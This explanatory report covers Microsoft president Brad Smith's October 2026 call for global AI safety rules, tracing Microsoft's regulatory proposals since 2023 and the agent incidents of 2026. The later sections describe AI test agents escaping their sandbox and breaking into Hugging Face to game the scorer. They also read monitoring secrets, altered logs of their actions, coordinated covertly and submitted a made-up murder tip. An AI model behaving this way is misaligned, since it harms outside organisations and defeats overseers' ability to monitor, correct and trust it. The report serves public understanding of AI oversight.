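# Brad Smith's call for global AI safety rules, October 2026

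## The call, its speaker and the terms needed to follow it

In October 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for global safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), with Britain in the lead. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," Smith told the BBC in an interview that came out on 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*. He added that every carton of milk in a grocery store is subject to safety rules and inspection. Smith proposed an emergency brake that would let authorised people pause, slow or shut down an AI system while it is running. He also proposed a legal duty on companies to write incident reports when their systems do something harmful or unauthorised, and to tell the victims. Finally, he wanted government evaluators to examine the most capable models before release.

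### Brad Smith and Microsoft

Smith is vice chair and president of Microsoft, but Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive, runs the company. Smith handles its dealings with law and government. Linda Lacina, who interviewed Smith for a World Economic Forum podcast, introduced him as a 30-year Microsoft veteran in charge of about 2,000 people in business, legal and corporate affairs. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ai is the new electricity but beware of the North-South divide*, the journalist Luca Tremolada called Smith the company's main interlocutor with governments and compared the job to a foreign minister's. So a call for regulation from Smith is a statement of company policy. Nadella had published a post on the containment of AI systems two days before the interview appeared.

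Microsoft makes money from AI in several ways, so a rule for companies that develop models would affect a different part of its business than a rule for companies that rent out computers.

AI developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train a model and then to run it for customers, and many of them rent the chips. Microsoft rents out computing power, storage and AI tools through its Azure business (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, which was 48% more than a year earlier and a little over a third of Microsoft's total revenue of $92.3 billion. In the same three months, Microsoft put $45.2 billion into capital spending, which includes data centres, and added 24 data centres.

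OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and the GPT models, is both a customer of Azure and an investment. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the latter's restructuring in October 2025, a stake it then valued at roughly $135 billion. By September 2026 the share had slipped to 24%, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in that one quarter, about 11% of the total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, points out that this is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. Part of the money pays for cloud services and part is a share of OpenAI's own revenue, and Microsoft has not disclosed the split. (The cloud part presumably also counts towards the Azure figure, so the two numbers should not be added together.)

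The current terms between Microsoft and OpenAI date from April 2026. In *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remain OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but that OpenAI could now serve customers through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though other companies may now license them too.

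That licence matters for the products Microsoft sells under its own name. The best known are the Copilot assistants, including one for office work and one for programmers. Microsoft now gives this side of its business a lot of weight. It reports Azure and the business part of its Microsoft 365 office software as a single division called Agents and Infra. That division took in $76.8 billion in the September quarter, more than four fifths of all revenue, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

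Microsoft also builds its own models, under the label MAI (for Microsoft AI). Until 2025 its contract with OpenAI restricted this work, though accounts differ on how tightly. The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*, a Bloomberg report, describes a ban on building powerful general-purpose AI tools. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban on using OpenAI's research to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. AGI usually means a system that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work.

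On either account, the restriction ended in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that it could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The one remaining condition is that if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared that AGI exists, thresholds on computing power apply to the resulting models. The two companies set those thresholds far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

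When Smith spoke, Microsoft had not yet caught up with the leading developers. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the Microsoft AI unit, was aiming to release state-of-the-art models by 2027. Five weeks after the interview, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced a set of mostly specialised models for work such as programming, cybersecurity and image generation. Their main selling point is price. MAI Code 2, for instance, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that Microsoft is also working on a general-purpose model to compete with the most advanced ones.

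### Models and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through training rather than by hand. The training process adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well on large amounts of data.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In autumn 2026 the group included GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. The group keeps changing, and a model can drop out of it without being altered. It excludes systems that excel at only one kind of task. MAI Code 2 is not a frontier model, however close it comes to the best in coding, because a model tuned for everyday programming will do less well at advanced mathematics or scientific research. This definition is too loose for a law, so legislators who want to single out frontier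 models need a measurable criterion, such as the amount of computing used in training.

Control of a model depends on who holds its weights. Most frontier developers keep their weights private. Customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model without asking, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Microsoft does something in between with its MAI models, licensing the weights to customers who want to adapt a model to their own business but not publishing them.

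An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps with little human involvement. A person or company, the operator, sets the task. The model writes an instruction for one of the tools, ordinary software carries it out and sends back the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next instruction. This loop may run a handful of times or many thousands, and nobody has to look at the steps in between.

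Hindustan Times' *AI is less regulated than milk* recounts a small incident that the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Claude was carrying out tasks on a website when it sent in a made-up tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The message ended up as spam, so police investigators there never received it. An ordinary chatbot could have made up the same story, but it would have appeared only on one person's screen, whereas Claude was acting as an agent and could submit it.

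A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside what its operator authorised. The term does not imply intent. If nobody had authorised Claude to send tips about crimes, it was a rogue agent when it did so, whether the cause was a badly worded instruction, a flaw left over from training or misleading text on a web page. An agent that breaks into a bank for a criminal is a different problem. It is not rogue, because its operator asked for the break-in.

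### Promises, rules, tests and approvals

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that covers only the companies that make it and that no authority can enforce as such. The most prominent one at the time of Smith's interview was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which the leaders of several AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and no timetable, as SMARTmania's *I mléko je regulovanější než AI, stěžuje si prezident Microsoftu* notes. A company that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation, and in some countries a regulator might treat a false public promise as deception, but neither gives an official the power to order the company to do what it promised.

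A binding rule is a legal duty enforced by a penalty or an order. It applies to every company within its scope, including those that would never have volunteered, but its reach is limited by borders. No world authority can impose safety rules on AI companies directly, so "global rules" would in practice mean either a treaty that governments then put into their own law, or national laws similar enough for a company to follow them all at once.

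Smith's second proposal contains two separate duties, incident reporting and victim notification. An incident report is a written account of a harmful or unauthorised act by an AI system, which the company sends to an authority or publishes. Victim notification means telling the person or organisation whose system or data the act affected. If an agent got into a hospital's network, the developer could carry out either duty without the other, for example by reporting the intrusion to a regulator but not telling the hospital.

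Smith's third proposal depends on the difference between testing a model and approving it. In pre-release testing, outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. They can report any serious faults they find, but they cannot stop the release. Under pre-release approval, the law forbids the release until an authority agrees to it. Similarly, an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it.

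A law can require a company to submit its model for testing and still let the company decide whether to release it. To understand any scheme, a reader therefore needs to know whether the company may refuse the test and whether the examiner may block the release.

Reports of the interview do not make clear which of these Smith meant. MyJoyOnline's *AI is less regulated than milk, says Microsoft president* says that he wanted rules on when outside evaluators should "sign off" on a product, which suggests approval. The article also says that independent government evaluators would "vet" new technology, which could mean either. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* mentions only evaluation by independent government bodies. The difference matters to developers because they could still release a product after an embarrassing test result, but not after being refused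 approval.

### AISI, the European Union and the White House

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Straits Times reports that the major developers give it access to their models before release under voluntary agreements. A company can withdraw that access, as Anthropic did for a time in autumn 2026 after Trump asked developers to stop sharing unreleased systems with the institute.

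The European Union (EU) is a group of 27 countries with a common body of law. Its AI Act sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses, with separate duties for general-purpose models. When Smith contrasted London with "Brussels", where the EU has its main institutions, he meant the EU as a regulator.

The White House is the office of the US president. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the United States. In October 2026, Trump held that the AI industry should regulate itself so that American companies would not lose ground to Chinese ones. The president can put pressure on companies and direct federal agencies, but only Congress can pass a new federal statute.

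## 2023 to early 2026: what Microsoft had asked governments for

Microsoft had already asked in 2023 for much of what Smith called for in October 2026. The company had proposed an emergency brake, though only for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids. It had also asked for outside testing before release and for international coordination. Its 2023 proposals did not include the duty to tell victims, and Smith was then looking to the European Union and the G7 for leadership more than to Britain. In 2025 and early 2026, he talked mostly about getting AI adopted around the world.

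### From dialogue to a blueprint

On 2 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Smith published a blog post calling for a wider discussion of AI among companies, governments and others. Axios' *Microsoft's president calls for dialogue on AI* noted at the time that he did not ask for any specific regulation. He thought the issues were too important to leave to technologists, but that it would be wrong to exclude the pioneering companies from the regulatory process.

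By May he had specific requests. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and on 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a system of licences for the most capable models. Nine days later the company published Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a blueprint with a foreword by Smith and five proposals:

1. Governments should build on existing safety frameworks. Microsoft had in mind the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. It suggested an executive order under which companies that sell certain important AI systems to the federal government would have to attest that they follow the framework.
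2. The law should require emergency brakes in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic.
3. Legal duties should follow the layers of the technology, with different rules for applications, for powerful models and for the data centres that run them. The licensing scheme belongs here.
4. Companies and governments should make AI more transparent, and academics and non-profit organisations should get access to it. Microsoft wanted a public register of high-risk systems, labels on AI-generated video and sound, and more computing power for university researchers.
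5. Governments and companies should work together to use AI against the problems that new technology brings. Microsoft's examples of such cooperation were its support for Ukraine and the Christchurch Call, a 2019 agreement between governments and technology companies to stop people livestreaming and spreading videos of terrorist attacks.

These proposals varied widely in what they would have required of the industry. The third would have created a regulator with power over every frontier developer, while the fifth put no legal duty on anyone.

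### How the licences would have worked

Microsoft did not want licences for ordinary applications, because it thought existing law mostly covered them. For example, a law that bars banks from racial discrimination in mortgage lending still applies when a bank uses AI. Microsoft's proposed new rules would start with the models underlying those applications.

Only a small number of "highly capable" models would have needed a licence, roughly the frontier models of the time. Microsoft suggested first identifying them by the amount of computing used in training. It admitted that this measure was imperfect, since better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computing. It therefore wanted governments to move quickly to a threshold based on a model's abilities in areas that matter for safety and security, though setting one would first require research. A new government agency would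 have run the scheme.

Under these rules, a developer training a successor to GPT-4 would first have had to find a licensed data centre or obtain a licence for its own, and tell the agency about the training run in advance. It would then have had to assess the model for risks, including dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test it at several checkpoints. The developer would have needed a deployment licence to release the model, with the permitted uses depending on the remaining risks. It would have had to keep monitoring the model after release.

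The scheme therefore amounted to pre-release approval. Microsoft also wanted developers to tell the agency promptly about anything that mattered for safety, which is the blueprint's closest equivalent to the incident reports of October 2026.

Microsoft proposed a separate licence for data centres because few sites have enough chips to train a frontier model, which makes them a convenient place to enforce the rules. To qualify, an operator would have had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly show that it complied with export controls. It would then have had to protect the models from attack and share information about threats with the developer and the agency. For sensitive uses, it would have had to know who its customers were, as banks must to detect money laundering. Microsoft also suggested a duty to report any computing use that looked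 like a large training run.

Microsoft would have needed such licences itself. It had built OpenAI a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and OpenAI had developed GPT-4 on it. Microsoft stressed that smaller operators could qualify too, and that developers would have several suppliers. Kahn (2023), in the Fortune article *Microsoft*, published the same day as the blueprint, still raised the worry of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out.

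Kahn's most concrete example was open-weight models, whose developers could hardly comply with a duty to know their customers because anyone can download the models and use them for almost anything. Kahn also mentioned a start-up, Together, that proposed to train large models on spare computing capacity, including people's laptops. This would have bypassed the licensed data centres.

Not all AI companies called for a new agency. In a policy paper published the same week, Google instead asked existing regulators to extend their rules to AI.

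### International codes and voluntary promises

In Brussels on 29 June 2023, Smith set out how the blueprint could apply internationally. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith (2023) supported the risk-based approach of the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating, and many of the Act's duties. He also wanted the G7, a group of seven advanced economies, to develop a voluntary code with India and Indonesia taking part. Its key elements would include emergency brakes and licences for the most capable models, and countries that signed would agree to adopt these in their national systems.

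Smith's model was the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets common safety standards for aircraft. Those standards allow an aircraft to fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. Smith argued that an AI system certified as safe in one country should likewise be able to qualify as safe in another. This would also save companies that sell worldwide a good deal of money. He thought high-risk systems might require new international agencies.

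On the same trip he told Euronews that he fully expected a voluntary code to become mandatory, but that it was "good to get it right" first. He also discussed existential risk, the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Pitchers's headline, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*, is stronger than what Smith said, which was that people will recognise that AI is not an existential risk if they build brakes at several layers and do it well.

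Microsoft's confidence rested partly on tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, which had found that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could not evade human oversight and make themselves hard to shut down. The tests covered only models from early 2023, and Microsoft itself called for continued research.

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and Microsoft added several of its own. *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2023) listed 14. Some concerned its own conduct. If Microsoft trained a new and highly capable model, it would write a safety plan beforehand and have independent experts search for dangerous capabilities before release. Most of the models it sold were OpenAI's, and for those it promised only to refer customers to the test results OpenAI made available. It also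 promised to follow the NIST framework, to publish a yearly report on its handling of AI, and to build brakes into any system of its own that used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure.

In other commitments on the list, Microsoft promised to support laws creating a licensing regime, a new regulator and a national register of high-risk systems. It could keep these promises even if none of the laws passed.

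In late October 2023, shortly before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Microsoft (2023) answered the government's questions in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, its last big statement of the year. Microsoft supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for frontier models. One reason for coordination appears in the July commitments. A developer's weights are easy to move between countries, so a licence that applies in only one may achieve little.

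The same document describes a joint Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI had run since 2021. The board reviewed models above certain capability thresholds, including GPT-4, before their first release. This shows that pre-release review was feasible, but the board could not replace an independent examiner because its members came from two companies that both stood to earn money from the release.

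### 2025: adoption and competition with China

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and began removing what he saw as barriers to AI. He revoked the executive order on AI that his predecessor, Joe Biden, had signed in October 2023.

Smith testified before a Senate Judiciary panel in September 2023 on "Oversight of A.I." (Miller, 2023, in *Transcript*), and before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 at a hearing entitled "Winning the AI Race". At the 2025 hearing, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*, Smith, Altman and two other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. They also asked lawmakers to support investment in infrastructure and training. Senator Maria Cantwell praised the point in Smith's written testimony that the country needed hundreds of thousands of new electricians.

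Altman made the bluntest rejection of regulation that Lima-Strong quotes. Two years after asking for licences, he said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Smith's most prominent remark was about China. He told the senators that the race between the United States and China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. Smith had changed the subject since 2023, but his remark is weaker evidence of a turn against regulation than Altman's.

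He developed the point two months later on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank on whose board he sits. In the episode, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025), he recalled that Chinese makers of telephone equipment had used subsidies to drive American and European suppliers out of Africa. He wanted American AI to reach the continent before Chinese AI did. He said this could happen only if the US government did not make its export controls too restrictive and other countries could trust American technology.

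Smith accepted some export controls. He proposed to copy the agreements under which the United States exports civilian nuclear technology, which are meant to keep the buyer from making weapons. American companies and approved partners would run secure data centres abroad and meet conditions on their use. These somewhat resembled the licensed data centres proposed in 2023, but the earlier licences would have controlled who could develop a frontier model and how, while the new conditions would make it safe to sell American AI abroad. Such sales were also good for Microsoft, which was then spending more than $80 billion a year on data centres.

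### The remark in India

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Smith announced another voluntary scheme, the Trusted Tech Alliance, in which 16 companies from 11 countries committed to shared principles and independent assessments, according to GZERO Media (2026).

On 18 February, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Smith said that AI companies can behave well without legislation on matters like child safety and the future of work, according to a paraphrase in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (Hersey, 2026). He added that the companies already know what is right, while governments are still debating new laws. These remarks seem hard to reconcile with his call for global safety rules eight months later.

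That debate was going on at the summit itself. The German broadcaster DW reported that France and several other Western countries were planning laws to protect children online. President Emmanuel Macron named protecting children from AI as a priority for the G7. Smith's main theme that day was unequal access. Agarwal (2026), in *'Urgent need to bridge global AI divide'*, quotes Smith's figures from a session on trusted AI, which show that 25% of working-age people in the richer global north were using AI at the end of 2025, against 14% in the global south. The summary of the session in CUTS CCIER's *THE TALK* (2026) also treats unequal access as the central risk, with responsible governance as one of several remedies.

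In this setting, Smith may have meant that companies should act without waiting for legislators, or that the laws were unnecessary. Hersey's paraphrase fits either reading. In both cases Smith was talking about children and jobs, not rogue agents or the testing of frontier models, so the remark does not directly contradict what he asked for in October. Its tone is still very different from 2023, when Microsoft wrote of frontier models that society should not rely on "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

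Smith gave a keynote the next day, and the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026) contains no call for binding rules. He asked the countries that host AI summits to set clear goals, agree on how to measure them and check every year whether they had made 12 months of progress. He also argued that AI would lead people to attempt more, as washing machines had. A load of laundry once took six to eight hours and now takes 30 minutes, he said, and people responded by expecting cleaner clothes. He did say in an interview during the summit that Microsoft was ready to help India develop a framework for safe and responsible AI, according to NDTV's *'The World's Largest AI Classroom Is In India'*.

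### What became of the five proposals

By early 2026 the United States had enacted very little of the blueprint. The NIST framework in the first proposal remained voluntary, although Microsoft had promised to follow it and to attest in its contracts that it was doing so.

The proposal on brakes got further in Europe than in the United States. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, and the high-risk category includes some systems used in critical infrastructure. These duties had not yet taken effect. Congress had passed no equivalent, so the United States had only Microsoft's promise about its own systems.

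The results on transparency were mixed. Microsoft kept its promise to publish a yearly report, and its policy blog lists the 2025 edition as published on 20 June 2025. In January 2024 the US government began a pilot programme to give researchers computing power, and Microsoft was one of the contributors. The EU's AI Act required a database of high-risk systems and labels for AI-generated content, but those duties too had not yet taken effect.

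The partnerships in the fifth proposal were voluntary from the start. In February 2024, for example, Microsoft and other technology companies agreed to act against deceptive AI content in elections.

Congress did not create the licences or the agency that the licensing scheme called for. Biden's executive order adopted a small part of the idea by requiring developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share safety test results, but this requirement ended with the order. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need its approval to release a model. Smith had also stopped pressing the idea in his main speeches, and he did not mention licences for models in the CSIS podcast or the New Delhi keynote.

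## Spring to September 2026: agents break into systems and Washington answers with a voluntary accord

### The "Mythos moment"

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but it proved extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. Software makers can use such a model to find and repair their own mistakes, but criminal gangs and hostile governments can use it to find ways to break into systems. Anthropic therefore limited access to the US government and selected testers to give defenders a head start. The Economist called this the "Mythos moment".

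Smith discussed it in May with former prime minister Rishi Sunak in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of his podcast Tools and Weapons. Sunak advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, so neither man was a neutral observer. Smith said security officials had tended to worry first about biological weapons, but cyberattacks had turned out to be the real issue. One reason is that far more people attempt cyberattacks every day than try to make a virus or a nuclear bomb. Sunak was fairly confident that the biggest banks could defend themselves, but he worried more about utilities and smaller financial firms, which are not used to investing in the latest defences.

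Smith objected mainly to how the decision to hold Mythos back was made. The United States had no law requiring developers to submit frontier models to the government before release, because people there had concluded that innovation would move faster without one. Yet Anthropic now had perhaps the world's best model and could not release it. Smith attributed this largely to White House persuasion, and also to good people stopping to think. He said the arrangement might work "for the month of May", but he knew few people who thought it could last.

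As a bare minimum, Sunak wanted a threshold for deciding which developers must submit their models, and an independent expert body to assess the risks. He preferred a body linked to the government, which would have access to the security services. But he stressed that he had not set up AISI as a regulator and had passed no AI law in office, so it is unclear how much of this he wanted to make binding.

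Five months before the October interview, Smith was already suggesting a return to the British approach, asking whether it was time to "go back to Bletchley Park a second time". He also repeated his 2023 comparison with aircraft certification. He said a wide agenda makes it harder to hold a large group of countries and companies together. Sunak agreed, citing the EU as a regulator that had gone too far.

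### Control of releases without written rules

In June an executive order set up a voluntary process for the US government to review frontier models before release. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the order explicitly avoided a licensing system. On paper, developers could therefore decline the review and release a model without government approval.

In practice the government went further that same month, when the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, so they are an odd tool for taking a product away from American customers. According to Smith, officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market. When Anthropic refused, they applied the controls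 in a way that forced it to withdraw the model at home as well as abroad. Legal experts doubted that the decision would have survived a court challenge, because export controls were not designed for models that customers use over the internet.

A few weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to hold back the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and limit early access to government-vetted partners. This time they relied on pressure alone. Neither restriction lasted long. Fable 5 came back in early July, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch of GPT-5.6 for 9 July.

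The government never published a standard for either case. It did not say who counted as a "trusted partner" or which models it would want to vet in future. Nolan reports that critics said the policy looked something like a licensing regime without a law behind it. The National (2026) observed that the White House, despite its stated commitment to deregulation, had been quick to regulate Anthropic.

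Smith made his complaint in the interview with Nolan, which appeared on 9 July. "Everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation," he said, but the country already had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and businesses could not plan on that basis. He said the government was right to act against Fable after learning of what it considered an urgent risk, but that export controls were the only regulatory tool it had found. He also said that frontier models need to be assessed before release, and asked for light-touch regulation with enough power to do what was necessary.

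Several foreign politicians took the withdrawal of Fable as a warning about depending on American technology. One in France compared it to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and a British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost access overnight. Smith thought they had mistaken an attempt to withdraw the model from everyone for an attempt to cut off foreigners. But he accepted that people abroad would not buy American services without some certainty of supply. A written rule on when a government may withdraw a model would be commercially useful to a company that sells AI around the world, whether or not it made anyone safer.

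### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online repository where developers share models and datasets. The attack had begun by the time the interview came out, and OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week.

OpenAI had asked the agents to solve the problems in ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some of the problems were so hard that the experts who wrote them thought they might be impossible. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype did most of the work. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately run the test without some of the safeguards on its public products, to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed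 to attack only the targets in the test, without open access to the internet, but they got onto the internet anyway. This report calls them rogue agents because OpenAI had authorised them to break into practice targets, not into a real company.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service, and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords or similar credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other online services. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to its security monitoring.

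Hugging Face's first disclosure, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. If the agents had altered these, the harm could have spread to every customer who installed them.

Investigators disagreed at first about the purpose of the attack. In July OpenAI said the agents were looking for the solutions to the test. In August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They concluded that the agents could already produce the required answers without solving the problems properly, and that they attacked mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept those answers as genuine. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 1,200 agents exchanged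 about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Some also altered records of what they had done.

The second explanation has much more evidence behind it, including the agents' written reasoning. It is also more worrying, because the agents were trying to deceive the system that checked them as well as cheating on a test by searching for leaked answers. OpenAI found in its own report that its training may have encouraged this sort of behaviour, because it had sometimes rewarded models for completing a task by unintended means.

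The order in which people found out is important for Smith's later proposals:

- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents going online when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test.
- The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.
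- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate. It found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

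In its statement, OpenAI credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. That may be true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and told the public. An emergency brake would not have helped much in July unless somebody at OpenAI had known there was something to stop. In June somebody did have a warning, and the problem was judgement.

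Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it used AI to sort through security alerts. When it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial frontier models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The episode does show that those safeguards can hinder defenders, and that rules restricting open-weight models could hurt defenders too.

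Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted with "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the incident would still raise questions about liability and disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives had pressed OpenAI for details. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions at a round table the day before.

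OpenAI shut down the prototype, tightened its monitoring, paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of Astra. It published a 37-page report on 26 August but left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the wording contributed. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents.

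### More cases

Anthropic and Meta announced in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had got into real systems during tests. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The number of published cases is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it depends on how hard a company looks for cases and how many it chooses to disclose.

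Claude did not have to break into anything to submit the false tip about a murder in Philadelphia, so better defences against hacking would not necessarily have prevented it. The tip ended up as spam, but spam filtering is a weak safeguard, and a person outside the company might have had to deal with it.

### Calls for a slower pace

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in developing frontier models. He was concerned about whether companies could safely develop and control increasingly complex agents. Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

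Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a slower pace for the most advanced models, though not a halt. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman was sympathetic but less specific. He told Reuters that the Hugging Face attack was "a warning shot" and that the laboratories should now coordinate to keep control of the technology (*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, The Indian Express). Asked about pacing, he said it was a good time for everybody to have the conversation and "take a breath".

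Some people inside the industry wanted stronger controls. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could lead to human extinction without them. President Trump dismissed such fears as "a hoax", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

The companies' business plans did not obviously slow down. On 29 September OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In a leaked prospectus for its own share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"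 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes all of this as happening around a single day. Amodei and Altman may each have sincerely wanted a slowdown that bound everyone, but these plans suggest that neither was going to slow down very far without one.

### Microsoft's draft Code of Conduct

On 14 September, Microsoft opened a consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Suleyman described the 37-page draft as a constitution of sorts. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft summarised it as "People matter more than AI."

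The Code covers only the MAI models that Microsoft trains itself. It would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it does not apply to the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that a model must put the Code first, then the operator's policies, then the user's instructions. For example, a bank that runs a model for its customers could restrict what the model discusses, and a customer could ask for shorter answers, but neither could switch off two sets of top-priority rules.

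Microsoft calls one of these sets the Absolute Constraints. They forbid a model to help with things like chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, child sexual abuse material and unlawful surveillance of civilians. They still allow authorised security work, including searching for software flaws. This exception is sensible after what Hugging Face's staff experienced, but it requires someone to establish who is authorised.

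The other set, the Human Control Requirements, is closer to what Smith talked about in October. A model must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must stay within its permitted task and use only the access it needs. It may not set its own goals, get around the restrictions of its environment, hide its actions from human auditors or continue after its permission expires. If it cannot finish a task without breaking a rule, it should drop the task.

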